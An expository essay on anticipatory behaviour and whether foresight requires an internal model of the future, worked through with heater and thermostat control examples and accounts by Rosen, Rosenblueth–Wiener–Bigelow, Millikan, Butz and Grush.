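# Anticipatory representation: foresight, reactive control and whether one needs a model of the future

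## Anticipation and the three uses of a representation

Anticipatory behaviour suits a later condition and begins before that condition arises. For example, a bear fattens before winter, and a goalkeeper dives before the ball arrives. Biologists, engineers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about when such behaviour amounts to foresight, which means acting now in light of what may happen later and adjusting when that changes. Much of the disagreement concerns representation. A representation is, roughly, something that stands in for something else, as a map stands in for a town. According to many accounts of foresight, a system needs an inner stand-in for the future before it can act in light of what may happen.

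Suppose a small heater in a stone house needs most of a day to warm the walls once they have gone cold. At ten in the evening the room is at 20 degrees, the air outside is at 6, and the heater comes on. By two in the morning the air outside has fallen to −4, and the room is still warm. Coming on hours before the cold does not by itself show that the heater foresaw it. A timer that starts the heater at ten every night from November to March would produce the same result. So would a controller that uses the weather forecast to work out when to start, or a neighbour who read the forecast and pressed the switch, in which case the foresight was the neighbour's. An obvious test is whether the heater would have stayed off if the forecast had been for a mild night. The controller passes this test and the timer does not, but people who agree on that can still disagree about why passing matters and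 whether anything inside the controller counts as a representation.

### Rosen's definition and the two times of an anticipation

Much of the literature starts from a definition by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and uses it to change its present state according to a prediction about a later time. In *Anticipatory Systems*, first published in 1985, Rosen (2012) argued that much biological behaviour, perhaps most, works this way, from the molecular level upwards. He wanted to know what follows from having such a model, whether or not it is a good one.

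Poli (2014), in *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*, lays out the parts of Rosen's scheme: a system whose future matters (here, the house), a model of that system, and effectors through which the model can act on the system or its inputs (here, the heater and its switch). The model has to run faster than the system. A short program can simulate a night's cooling in a fraction of a second, so at ten in the evening it already has a predicted temperature for the house at dawn. The designer must also divide the possible states of the house into desirable and undesirable ones. The effectors do nothing while the modelled house stays in a desirable state. When it enters an undesirable one, they start to act on the real house, so the system tends to prevent the state it predicted.

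Rosen's definition makes having a model part of what "anticipatory" means, so adopting it for anticipation in general settles by stipulation that anticipation needs a model. It works better as a description of one kind of mechanism, with "anticipatory behaviour" kept as the neutral term for what an observer can see, whatever produces it. Poli also calls the definition preliminary, because it covers only model-based anticipation, and asks whether there are implicit forms. He concludes that all anticipation rests on internal models, some of which the system is not aware of, but others in the field reject this view.

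An anticipation also has two times, as Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, points out: the time at which it occurs and the time that it concerns. On 23 December and again on 24 December a person can anticipate what 25 December will be like, and these are two anticipations of one day. Chrisley builds this into the usual equation for an anticipatory system. With x for the state of the system and F for the rule by which it changes, the equation becomes

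x(t+1) = F( x(t), x\*(t+1, t) )

where x\*(t+1, t) is the state that the system, at time t, anticipates for time t+1. The earlier form of the equation had only x\*(t+1), without the second index. That is enough for a system that anticipates each moment once, just before it comes. It is too little for the heater's controller, which may have −1 degrees for two in the morning when it consults the forecast at six and −4 when it consults it again at ten. Foresight includes adjusting when the outlook changes, and the second index is what allows one to write down that an outlook has changed.

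Chrisley also adds a term for input, because the weather affects a house and the bare equation describes a system that nothing outside can disturb. The system's anticipation of its next state then depends on an anticipation of its input. The controller cannot predict how warm the room will be at dawn without a value for the outside temperature, and if its output affects what it will later sense, it needs a value for that output too.

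None of this requires the future to act on the past. Rosen said that, strictly speaking, an anticipatory system is one whose present change depends on future circumstances, and he noted that science routinely excludes such systems because they would violate causality. A predictive model avoids this problem by serving, in his phrase, to "pull the future into the present". The model's state at ten o'clock moves the switch at ten o'clock, and the model reached that state from readings already taken. Poli says more loosely that future states may determine present changes, but this too holds only of modelled future states. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, describe the model as running in a surrogate time, ahead of the time in which the world unfolds, and add that this involves no retrocausality. Chrisley discusses only systems whose equations describe ordinary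 causal dependence.

Suppose instead that the cold front turns north at midnight and the night stays mild. The heater still came on at ten. The forecast of frost could have caused that, but the frost itself could not, because it never happened.

### One forecast, three uses

Tonight's forecast is for frost by two in the morning and a minimum of −4. People and machines can use it in at least three ways.

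An engineer reading the heater's log finds that the heater started while the room was still warm. She explains the early start by saying that the heater expected a frost, and she predicts that it will start early tomorrow if tomorrow's bulletin is similar. The expectation she ascribes to the heater is an *explanatory representation*, one that an observer attributes to a system to explain or predict its behaviour. The weather service has also sent the bulletin to the householder, and in that role the forecast is a *communicative representation*, one that someone produces for a receiver, such as a warning or a stated plan. The controller stores the value −4 and calculates from it when to start the heater. The stored value is a *guiding representation*, an inner state that the system itself uses, as a stand-in for something, to select or steer its action.

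This analytic distinction sorts what people and machines do with a representation. One bulletin can serve all three purposes in a single evening, but the three uses can also occur separately.

In the timer example, the representation serves only to explain. A neighbour who doesn't know how the heater is wired notices that it always comes on before a frost, and says that it can tell when one is coming. This explanation works through a hard January but fails on the first mild evening, when the timer turns the heater on anyway, because nothing in the heater varies with the weather. Soto-Astorga and Letelier give a more careful example from biology, in which an observer summarises an organism's behaviour in a table of probabilities relating signals to actions. Physical processes in the organism produce the regularities, but Soto-Astorga and Letelier insist that the table is the observer's statistical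 description and not part of the organism.

A forecast can be communicated without being put to the other two uses. If a householder reads the bulletin and does nothing in response, the forecast has passed from a sender to a receiver, but no controller has acted on it and no one has used it to explain anything.

Guidance alone is the hardest use to illustrate, because describing a case already involves an observer. Suppose a sealed controller estimates the night's minimum temperature from its own sensors, times the heater by that estimate, and then overwrites it. The estimate never leaves the box, and nobody has ever wondered why the heater runs when it does. The estimate still affected what the heater did, and would have done so without an observer. A sceptic will reply that calling the value an estimate of the night's minimum, rather than a voltage that happens to close a switch, is itself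 an observer's explanation. That reply has some force, and a whole view of representation rests on it. Chrisley resists it at least in part. He observes that a stone does not become an anticipatory system because someone decides to see it as one, so the make-up of a system must put some limit on what observers can rightly ascribe to it.

A representation can have one of these uses without the others, so evidence for one use is weak evidence for another. Ascribing a forecast to a system may help us predict its behaviour even if the system contains no forecast, and a system may issue a forecast without acting on it.

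### How the world is, will be, would be and should be

Suppose a room is at 17 degrees, the thermometer on the wall reads 20, and the dial on the heater is set to 20. The thermometer is wrong and needs correcting, but the dial is fine and the room needs warming. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A thermometer's reading is meant to match the world, as a belief or a forecast is, whereas the world is meant to come to match the dial's setting, as with a goal. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, draws the same contrast between descriptive content, which can be true or false, and directive content, which specifies what its user should do and is satisfied or not by the result. Ward's everyday examples of directive content include a blueprint, the painted footprints that show travellers where to stand in an airport scanner, and the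 ultraviolet markings on flowers that direct insects to nectar.

"Model of the world" can therefore mean several things, and arguments about foresight go astray when they slide from one to another.

| A model of how the world | In the heater's case | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| is | 6 degrees outside at ten in the evening | The model is wrong |
| will be | −4 degrees outside at two in the morning | The forecast was wrong |
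| would be | 13 degrees in the room at dawn if the heater waits, 20 if it starts at ten | The model is wrong about what an action leads to |
| should be | 20 degrees in the room all night | The room has yet to reach its target |

The distinction between "is" and "will be" is less firm than the table makes it look. Chrisley asks whether an animal's inner state means that a predator will be here in thirty seconds or that a predator is now thirty seconds away, and he leaves open whether the answer makes any substantive difference. A controller that models how the world would be under different actions can check only its prediction for the action it takes. For example, if it starts the heater at ten, it can't check its prediction that the room would otherwise have reached 13 degrees by dawn.

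English wording can obscure the distinction in the last row of the table. "The room should be at 20 by midnight" may be a prediction or a requirement, and only the requirement has the direction of fit of a goal. A set point, the condition a controller acts to reach or maintain, is a requirement. A set point of 20 degrees carries no information about tonight's weather and would be the same before a heatwave. In Poli's account of Rosen's scheme, the goal is also separate from the model, which supplies the trajectory but not the division into desirable and undesirable states. Ward, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, allows for representations with both descriptive and directive content. An example would be a frost alarm whose signal both indicates the cold and serves as the command to turn on the heater.

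### A stand-in that can be wrong

Scientists use the word "representation" for very different things. *What are we talking about?*, a group statement on the concept in neuroscience and neighbouring fields, describes uses ranging from neural activity that merely correlates with a stimulus to a model of the world that can run offline, without current input. It reports that the group's own members hold opposing views on how best to define the term. Ward finds near consensus, at a high level of abstraction, that a representation is a state that stands in for something else. But there is no settled account of what it takes for a state to stand in for something.

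The main difficulty is keeping the notion of representation from covering everything. Ward draws on the philosopher William Ramsey, who pointed out that the immune system reacts reliably to infections, yet nobody would say its job is to represent them. Ramsey concludes that responding reliably to a condition is not enough to represent it, though other philosophers dispute this. Ward makes a parallel point about goals. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, the muscle contracts, but the firing merely triggers the contraction and does not represent a command to contract. The timer's contact is a trigger in this sense. Ward proposes that a directive state represents only if it helps to bring about an outcome in a way that is separable from any particular behaviour. A set point that makes one system heat, cool or close the blinds, whichever the room needs, would be a candidate.

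Separation from the present cause is similarly important on the descriptive side. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) treats this "causal decoupling" as the key to representation, meaning that a pattern in a system can be active in the absence of what would ordinarily produce it. Forecasts easily meet that condition. When a frost forecast is made at ten in the evening, for example, there is no frost yet to respond to.

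A representation must also be able to misrepresent, that is, to present things as being, or going to be, some way when they are not. Chrisley treats this as a requirement on any theory, so a theory fails if it says that a state is always about whatever caused it, because such a state could never be wrong. He also suggests that anticipation and error are the same underlying problem. An anticipation concerns a state of affairs that does not exist yet and may never exist, and a false belief concerns one that does not exist now, so an account of how a state can be about what is not the case would most likely cover both. On the night when the front turned north, the controller misrepresented the weather, provided that its −4 was a forecast. If the heater's fuse had blown on a night of real frost, the forecast would have been right but the goal would not have been satisfied. Neither description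 fits the timer. When it runs on a mild night it wastes fuel, but it is not wrong about the weather, because nothing in it is about the weather.

People disagree about how much of this is needed for foresight, and their answers fall into three broad views. The first is that a system has foresight only if some inner state stands in for the later condition and the system uses that state to decide what to do now. The second is that evolution, learning and continual interaction with the surroundings can fit a system so closely to what is coming that it needs no such state. The third is that representations are the interpreter's tools, justified by their use in explaining and predicting behaviour. Defenders of this third view can draw on *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), which raises doubt about whether neural representations really exist. Supporters of all three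 views could watch the stone house through the same night and agree on every reading and every movement of the switch, yet still disagree about whether the controller foresaw the frost.

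## Goals, forecasts and the difference from reactive control

An ordinary thermostat has a thermometer and a set point, say 20 degrees. It turns the heat on when the temperature is below 20 and off when it reaches 20. The set point is a one-number model of how the world should be, and it affects when the heater runs. Hardly anyone would say that the thermostat has foresight. Its control is reactive, which means that present input, or an error that has already occurred, determines each action. So a model of how the world should be is not enough for foresight.

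More detailed set points do not give a thermostat a forecast. A householder can program 20 degrees by day and 16 by night for the whole of next year, so the thermostat has hundreds of targets for future times. None of these targets indicates how the room's temperature will change if the heater stays off.

### Four rules for one gust

Suppose that the temperature of a room changes in steps according to

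T(t+1) = T(t) + u(t−1) − d(t)

Here T(t) is the temperature at step t, u is the heat a controller sends (a negative u is cooling), and d is the heat a gust of cold air takes away. The controller's heat arrives one step late, so heat sent at step 2 enters the room during step 3 and shows on the thermometer at step 4. The room starts at its target temperature of 20, and a single gust, d = 3, comes at step 3.

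The *reactive rule* sends heat equal to the current shortfall from 20 degrees, u(t) = 20 − T(t). At step 4 the thermometer reads 17, so the rule sends 3. At step 5 it still reads 17 because that heat hasn't arrived yet, so the rule sends another 3. The room receives six degrees of heat for a shortfall of three and climbs to 23, and the rule then overcools it in the same way. From step 4 the temperatures are 17, 17, 20, 23, 23, 20, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

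The *counting rule* also subtracts the heat it sent one step earlier: u(t) = 20 − T(t) − u(t−1). At step 5 this gives 20 − 17 − 3 = 0, so the rule sends no heat. The room's temperature is 17, 17, then 20, and it stays at 20.

The *fixed schedule* sends 3 at step 2 and nothing at any other time. It has no thermometer. The heat enters the room at the same time as the gust and cancels it, so the temperature never falls.

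The *forecasting rule* receives a forecast of gusts. It works out what the temperature will be two steps ahead if it sends nothing now, and sends the difference between that figure and the target. With r for the target and d̂ for the forecast gust, the rule is

u(t) = r(t+2) − [ T(t) + u(t−1) − d̂(t) − d̂(t+1) ]

At step 2 the bracket comes to 20 + 0 − 0 − 3 = 17, so the rule sends 3 and the room stays at 20. At step 3 the bracket comes to 20 + 3 − 3 − 0 = 20, and the rule sends nothing more.

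To prevent the fall at step 4, heat must leave the heater by step 2, before the gust arrives. A rule that waits for the thermometer to drop therefore cannot prevent the fall, however well it is tuned. Tuning does stop the swings, though. If the reactive rule sends half the shortfall at each step instead of all of it, the room still drops to 17, stays there for another step, rises to 18.5 and then 20, drifts a little above 20 and settles.

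The counting rule is harder to classify. If the forecast contains no gusts, the forecasting rule becomes the counting rule. The sum T(t) + u(t−1) is the temperature the room will have at the next step if no gust comes. The algebra is consistent with calling u(t−1) a memory of the last command or calling the sum a prediction. The rule's behavior during a fault gives some reason to call the sum a prediction. Suppose the heater's fuse blows just before the gust. The reactive rule then commands 3 at every step. The counting rule alternates between 3 and 0, because after each command of 3 it allows for heat that will never arrive. This looks like a mistake about the future, though only about the effects of the controller's own commands.

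### Moving the gust and lowering the target

When the gust comes at step 3, the fixed schedule and the forecasting rule send the same heat at the same time, so the room temperature is the same under both. The table gives the temperature at steps 4 to 9 when the gust comes at step 5 instead and the forecast changes to match.

| Rule | Gust at step 3 | Gust at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17, 17, 20, 23, 23, 20 | 20, 20, 17, 17, 20, 23 |
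| Counting | 17, 17, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 17, 17, 20, 20 |
| Fixed schedule | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 23, 23, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Forecasting | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |

The schedule overheats the room at steps 4 and 5, until the late gust happens to bring it back to 20. The forecasting rule sends no heat until step 4. An observer could not have told the two apart from the original case alone, even with a longer record of identical gusts. As with the timer in the stone house, the difference shows only when conditions change.

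The forecasting rule gets its forecast from outside, like a householder listening to a weather bulletin. *Introducing Anticipation* (2019) describes acting on a weather forecast as using an external model, and contrasts it with acting on one's own expectations. The rule did not predict the gust itself, but it does adjust the heat according to the forecast.

A forecast can also be wrong. If the gust forecast for step 3 never comes, the rule has already sent heat to offset it, and the room rises to 23 at step 4. Because the rule also uses the thermometer reading, it sends −3 at once, and the room is back at 20 by step 6. A false forecast therefore leaves the room too warm for two steps, just as an unforeseen gust leaves it too cold for two steps under the counting rule.

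Lowering the target shows something different. Return to the original gust at step 3, and suppose that the householder wants 18 degrees from step 4 onwards and has entered this in advance. The forecasting rule now sends 1 at step 2 instead of 3, and the gust takes the room down to 18, where it should be. The forecast has not changed at all. With the gust present or absent and the target at 20 or 18, the rule sends four different amounts at step 2:

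| | No gust forecast | Gust of 3 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Target 20 from step 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Target 18 from step 4 | −2 | 1 |

The fixed schedule sends 3 in all four cases. Under the forecasting rule, the goal and the forecast affect the heat separately, because changing either one while the other stays the same changes the heat.

### Feedback, feedforward and model predictive control

In engineering, *feedback* control acts on a measured error, as the reactive rule and the counting rule both do. *Feedforward* control acts on a disturbance, or on a known future demand, without waiting for an error to appear. Some feedforward control is reactive, so the term is not a synonym for foresight. For example, if the room has a wind gauge that registers the gust as it arrives at step 3, and the controller sends 3 immediately, the thermometer reads 17 at step 4 and 20 at step 5. The room is then cold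 for one step instead of two. The controller acted before any error appeared, but it acted on present input. To prevent the fall altogether, it would have needed information about the gust a step earlier.

The delay in the example is a simple version of a problem bodies have. Herreros-Alonso, Arsiwalla and Verschure, in *A Forward Model at Purkinje Cell Synapses Facilitates Cerebellar Anticipatory Control*, point out that anticipatory feedforward control can greatly outperform feedback control when signals take time to travel. It helps even without that delay, because a limb or an eyeball takes time to respond to a force. They simulated an eye following a moving target with a 50-millisecond delay in its error signal. With the settings they chose, the eye trailed the target by about 100 milliseconds under feedback control alone.

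*Model predictive control* extends the forecasting rule. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the results of various sequences of actions over some period ahead. It scores each sequence against the target, carries out only the first action of the best one, takes a new measurement and repeats the calculation. The forecasting rule is a very simple case that predicts two steps ahead with no limit on the heater, so one line of arithmetic finds the best action.

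Looking further ahead is worthwhile when the heater's output is limited. Suppose it can send at most 2 per step. The forecasting rule then sends only 2 at step 2, and the room falls to 19. A model predictive controller that looks one step further can send 1 at step 1 and 2 at step 2, so the room is at 21 when the gust arrives and at 20 afterwards. If the designer has scored a degree of cold as worse than a degree of warmth, the controller will choose this plan, which misses the target at step 3 in order to meet it at step 4. The reactive rule could never do this, because it only reduces the current error.

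The example also shows why handling a single gust is poor evidence of an inner model, since the fixed schedule handles one too. Theorems about success over a range of conditions, which some people read as proof that a good regulator must contain a model, don't apply to a single gust.

### The 1943 classification of purposive behaviour

Before engineers had most of these methods, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer wrote an essay that treated prediction as a special case of purpose. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to extrapolate an aircraft's track to where it would be when a shell arrived. The shell's flight time poses the same problem as the delay in the room, since a gunner who aims at the aircraft's current position will miss.

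Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by an object's output and its relation to input, deliberately ignoring the object's internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Some purposeful behaviour proceeds without feedback, as when a snake strikes at a frog too fast for the sight of the frog to correct the strike. Other purposeful behaviour is continuously corrected by the remaining error, and this kind can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba's behaviour is non-predictive because it follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of extrapolating the source's path. A cat's pursuit of a mouse is predictive because the cat runs towards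 where the mouse will be.

This scheme also classifies predictions by order. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict the stone's path as well.

The reactive rule fits the class of non-predictive feedback and shares its faults. Rosenblueth and his co-authors warned that inadequately damped feedback overshoots. They described a light-seeking machine that swings ever more widely until it misses its goal, and they compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as it nears the mouth. The reactive rule's swings stay the same size, but they would grow if the rule sent more than the shortfall each time.

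The forecasting rule makes a second-order prediction, since it allows for both the gust and its own heat in transit. The counting rule allows only for its heat in transit, like a thrower who predicts the path of the stone but not that of the target. The fixed schedule resembles a clock, which Rosenblueth and colleagues did not class as purposeful because its movement, though orderly, is not directed towards a specific final condition.

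So the scheme classifies the schedule and the forecasting rule very differently, although their output in the original case is identical. This is consistent with the 1943 method, in which one examines how output varies with input, because moving the gust varies the input. But observing one performance is not enough to apply the classification.

A more serious difficulty is that the scheme treats prediction as a kind of feedback, and defines feedback by the difference between an object's state at a given time and its goal. At step 2 the room is at 20 and the difference is zero, yet the forecasting rule sends 3 to correct a predicted error. A version of the rule with no thermometer would hold the room at 20 for as long as its forecasts were right. The 1943 table has no class for purposeful behaviour that predicts without feedback, so it would have to put this version in the same class as the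 snake.

### Implicit, payoff, sensory and state anticipation

*Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior* (Butz, Sigaud and colleagues, 2007) later classified anticipation by what happens inside the system, first dividing it into implicit and explicit kinds. In implicit anticipation, evolution or a designer has fitted a reactive program so well to its circumstances that the system appears to take consequences into account, although it has no explicit knowledge of them. The fixed schedule is an example, since any knowledge of the gust belonged to the person who set it. In explicit anticipation, present behaviour depends on a representation of the future. The system may anticipate payoff, sensory input or states.

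*Payoff anticipation* means having a value for each available action and choosing the action with the best value. Suppose a draught under the door always comes one step before a gust. A controller could try different amounts of heat after draughts, keep a score for how well each amount tends to turn out, and settle on sending 3. The scores would not include what temperature follows each amount. This is model-free learning, in which a system chooses by stored action values without working out consequences. If the gust moves to step 5, the draught moves to step 4 and the controller still works. But if the target drops to 18, the old scores no longer apply, and the controller keeps sending 3 until new experience corrects them.

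*Sensory anticipation* uses a prediction to improve perception. A controller that predicts a reading of 20 and gets a reading of 5 might test whether the thermometer is faulty before turning up the heat. Butz and colleagues also describe systems in which a large gap between prediction and observation directs attention or speeds up learning.

*State anticipation* uses predicted states to decide what to do, as the forecasting rule does. In a version that Butz and colleagues call preventive, the system simulates only what its habitual behaviour would lead to, and intervenes only if the result is undesirable. This takes less computation than comparing many courses of events. Rosen's scheme, in which the effectors stay idle while the modelled house remains in a desirable state, works in much the same way.

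It can be hard to tell from behaviour which of these mechanisms is at work. Some learning systems use a model offline, trying out imagined actions and updating their stored values from the results. When they act later, they use the stored values without planning. Butz and colleagues note that an observer often cannot distinguish this from planning on the spot. This weakens the lowered-target test, because a payoff controller that had rehearsed overnight with a target of 18 would send 1 at step 2 the next day, just as the forecasting rule does. To tell them apart, the householder would have to change the target too late for any rehearsal. Even then, the test would show only that the system was not relying on stored values at that moment, since a model may have produced those values earlier.

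### Representations that describe and direct at once

In the forecasting rule, an engineer can identify the target and the forecast separately. Ruth Millikan doubts that simple minds contain this division. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) discusses representations that describe and direct at the same time, like the frost alarm that also switches on the heater. She names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

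One of Millikan's examples is a hen's food call. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them. It can only perform that function if there is food where the hen is calling, so it also describes. Millikan assumes, as seems reasonable, that the call moves the chicks directly, without their first forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting a desire to eat, and inferring that they should go.

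Millikan argues that a pushmi-pullyu representation is more than a description joined to a command, and is more primitive than either. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure command only by combining it with facts. Both therefore require at least some capacity for practical inference, which an animal with only pushmi-pullyu representations does not need.

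A controller of this kind is easy to build for the room by wiring a draught sensor to the heater so that every draught makes the heater send 3. The signal in the wire both indicates that a gust is one step away and commands the heater to heat. When the gust moves to step 5, the signal comes at step 4 and the room stays at 20, so the wired controller succeeds where the fixed schedule failed. When the target drops to 18, the heater still sends 3 and leaves the room two degrees too warm, because no part of the controller represents the 20-degree target and could be set lower.

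The wired controller challenges any account on which foresight requires a separate goal and forecast. It acts before the gust and adjusts when the gust moves, so it has some claim to foresight, at least about one sort of event. But it cannot combine an old forecast with a new goal. This fits Millikan's view that storing information with no immediate use, and representing goals one does not yet know how to act on, are more advanced abilities.

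Goals and forecasts can also be hard to separate in more sophisticated control. In eye-blink conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone and, after a fixed delay, blows a puff of air at the eye. The animal at first blinks after the puff, but after training it blinks just before. Herreros-Alonso and colleagues propose a model in which the learned signal from the cerebellum enters the reflex controller where an error signal would. They call it a *counterfactual error* because it drives the reflex as an error would, although there is no error now and none on the way. Adding the signal to the set point would be mathematically equivalent.

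In the room example, raising the plain reactive rule's set point from 20 to 23 at step 2 only makes the rule send 3. The gust cancels the heat, and the temperature stays at 20. Nobody wanted the room at 23 degrees, and it was never about to reach 23. An engineer who inspected the set point at step 2 would mistake the extra three degrees for part of a goal, although they served as a forecast of the gust. To tell whether a signal is a goal or a forecast, the engineer has to vary the gusts and the householder's wishes independently and see which of them the signal follows, because its position in the circuit does not settle the question.

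The system built by Herreros-Alonso and colleagues includes a forward model, which predicts the effect of an action. The system uses this model during learning to work out how far each earlier input could have influenced the error that arrived later. The anticipatory signal itself is a weighted sum of present inputs. A model of consequences has shaped the response, but the animal would not need to run one when it blinks.

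Human intentions may be pushmi-pullyu representations of a different sort, in which the description and the directive have the same content. In the hen's call, they differ (there is food here; come and eat). An intention to catch the noon train directs a person's actions and also describes their future, so they can plan the rest of the day around it. Millikan argues that a brain that already represented what it was going to do would waste space by storing a second copy as a belief.

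The counting and forecasting rules also use one number as both a command and a record. The number 3 that commands the heater at one step serves at the next as a record of heat on its way. When the fuse blows, the heater produces no heat, which leaves the command unfulfilled and makes the record false at the same time. So even in the forecasting rule, where the target and the gust forecast are clearly distinct, part of the prediction comes directly from the rule's own commands. Some theories of predictive processing go much further and include an agent's preferences in the probabilistic model that generates its predictions.

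Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, raises a difficulty for the idea of pushmi-pullyu representations. Teleosemantics, which includes Millikan's theory, explains what a representation is about by its biological function. Artiga argues that if one adds to its core claims that simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, it follows that all representations are. The label would then no longer distinguish the hen's call from a belief about the boiling point of water, which was one of the main reasons for introducing it. One could respond by giving up the notion or by revising the theory of content. The contrast between the two controllers would survive either response, because lowering the target changes the forecasting rule's output but not the wired controller's.

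### Whether an unfulfilled goal is about the future

Some researchers would count the thermostat as anticipatory without any addition. MindRACES, a research group working on anticipation in artificial agents, holds in its *research themes* that any goal-directed system is necessarily anticipatory, because a representation of the goal state drives it and a mismatch with the current state triggers it. Butz and colleagues similarly conclude that goal-triggered behaviour is "never reactive but always anticipatory". They base this on the ideomotor principle, a psychological theory more than 150 years old, which holds that an image of the desired effect precedes and triggers an action.

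A thermostat's set point is not about the future just because the room has yet to reach it. A set point of 20 degrees is the same set point whether the room is at 17 or already at 20. If being unfulfilled made it about the future, it would become about the future whenever somebody opened a door and the room cooled, and would stop being so once the room warmed up.

A state can be unfulfilled without being about the future. A person who wishes they had shut the window last night has an unfulfilled wish about the past. A thermometer that reads 20 in a room at 17 also fails to match the world, but its reading is about the present.

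The reactive rule compares its target with the present temperature, T(t), whereas the forecasting rule uses r(t+2), the target for two steps ahead. The target was due to fall from 20 to 18 at step 4, so the forecasting rule was already using 18 at step 2. A goal for a later time can therefore affect what a controller does before that time, provided the controller can also estimate what conditions will be by then. A reactive controller could store the same schedule of targets, but it would not use the later ones until they took effect.

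Millikan's definition offers a better argument for the claim. It says that a directive representation has the function of guiding its user to bring about the condition that satisfies it. Effects come after causes, so any satisfaction the directive helps produce must come after the guidance. In this thin sense every directive is about the future, and so are recipes and blueprints. That seems right, but it doesn't give the thermostat foresight. The reactive rule has a directive in this sense and still lets the room fall to 17, because the directive contains no information about the gust. Nor does being about the future in this sense make the future a cause. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people took it to mean a cause that comes after its effect. They dropped that idea and kept the notion of purpose.

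The ideomotor version of the claim is stronger when it concerns people. Butz and colleagues have in mind images of currently achievable goals, such as the immediate effect of a movement. To have such an image, a person must have some idea of what the movement will do, which is already a kind of forecast. A thermostat's setting involves no such forecast, since a dial set to 20 stays there whether or not the heater works.

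MindRACES defines an expectation as a wish or goal about a future event combined with a belief that the outcome is possible, or more or less probable. A thermostat has at most the goal, because nothing in it varies with how likely the room is to reach 20 degrees by midnight.

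## The view that foresight needs an internal representation of the future

A frost due at two in the morning cannot affect anything at ten the evening before. If what a heater does at ten depends on whether a frost is coming, something present at ten must vary with the coming frost. Supporters of this view say it is an internal representation of the frost. But a barometer reading and a draught under the door can also vary with the coming weather, so supporters need to explain what a representation has that these lack.

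Pezzulo (2008), in *Coordinating with the Future*, contrasts a true cognitive mind with a merely adaptive system. A cognitive mind can build representations of things that do not exist, because they are not yet true or are only desired. It must produce these representations endogenously, rather than simply in response to current stimuli, and use them to select and guide its actions.

The wired controller, which sends heat whenever its sensor detects a draught, does not qualify, because the draught produces the signal. A daydream is endogenous, but it does not qualify if it guides no action. The controller in the stone house comes closer. It got the figure of −4 from a bulletin, but it calculated that the room would be at 13 degrees by dawn if it waited, and it started the heater because of that result. A thermostat's set point does not seem to qualify as a representation of something desired,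 even though it does not depend on any current stimulus, because the householder chose it and the thermostat cannot generate a target of its own.

Ordinary movements seem to involve something similar. Pezzulo's *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation* describes a 1990 experiment in which Rosenbaum and colleagues asked people to pick up a horizontal cylinder and bring one end of it to a target. People took the cylinder overhand or underhand depending on which end had to reach the target, and they accepted an awkward posture while carrying it so that their hand would finish in a comfortable one. Pezzulo concludes that people predict at least part of the final state when they plan a movement. The experiment is good evidence of anticipatory behaviour but weaker evidence of a prediction made on the spot, because adults have handled objects all their lives and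 may have learned which grips turn out well without working out why.

The argument that foresight *needs* representation is strongest when circumstances combine in new ways. With ten possible targets and ten possible gusts, a controller that stores a response to each pair needs a hundred entries, and it needs experience of every pair to fill them in. The forecasting rule handles all hundred with one line of arithmetic, including pairs not encountered before. Some philosophers call tasks that seem to require internal representation "representation-hungry".

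### Running a model without acting

Grush (2002), in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, proposes a mechanism that a brain could use to produce such representations. It draws on two ideas from engineering. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a Kalman filter combines a prediction with an imperfect measurement. An *emulator* is a forward model of the body or the surroundings that the brain builds and runs.

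When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy of the command, the *efference copy*, to the emulator. According to *The emulation theory of representation* (2004), the emulator then runs in parallel with the body and provides an expectation of what the senses will report. When the actual report arrives, the brain compares the two and corrects its estimate of the body's state. Let x̂(t) be the estimated state at step t, u(t) the command, f the forward model and z(t) the measurement. In the simplest case, where the senses measure the state directly, the prediction is

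p(t+1) = f( x̂(t), u(t) )

and the corrected estimate is

x̂(t+1) = p(t+1) + K [ z(t+1) − p(t+1) ]

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the measurement. If an emulator of the room predicts 20 degrees and a thermometer reads 17, the estimate is 20 when K is 0, 19 when K is one third, and 17 when K is 1. A Kalman filter calculates K from how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are, so K is small when the thermometer is unreliable.

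The brain can also run the emulator offline. It holds the command back from the muscles and sends only the copy to the emulator. No limb moves, so no feedback corrects the prediction, which amounts to setting K to 0. Each predicted state then becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Grush explains the experience of imagining a movement this way and extends the explanation to visual imagery. *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge* similarly describes long-range prediction as a chain of short predictions, made while the brain inhibits the movements.

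A controller with an emulator of the room could do the same at step 2, when the room is at 20 degrees and the forecast is for a gust of 3. Before the heater produces any heat, the controller tries two options in the emulator. Sending nothing gives 17 degrees at step 4, and sending 3 gives 20, so the controller sends 3. Errors build up when the emulator runs offline, because nothing corrects them. An emulator that adds a tenth of a degree too much at every step will be a whole degree too warm after ten steps.

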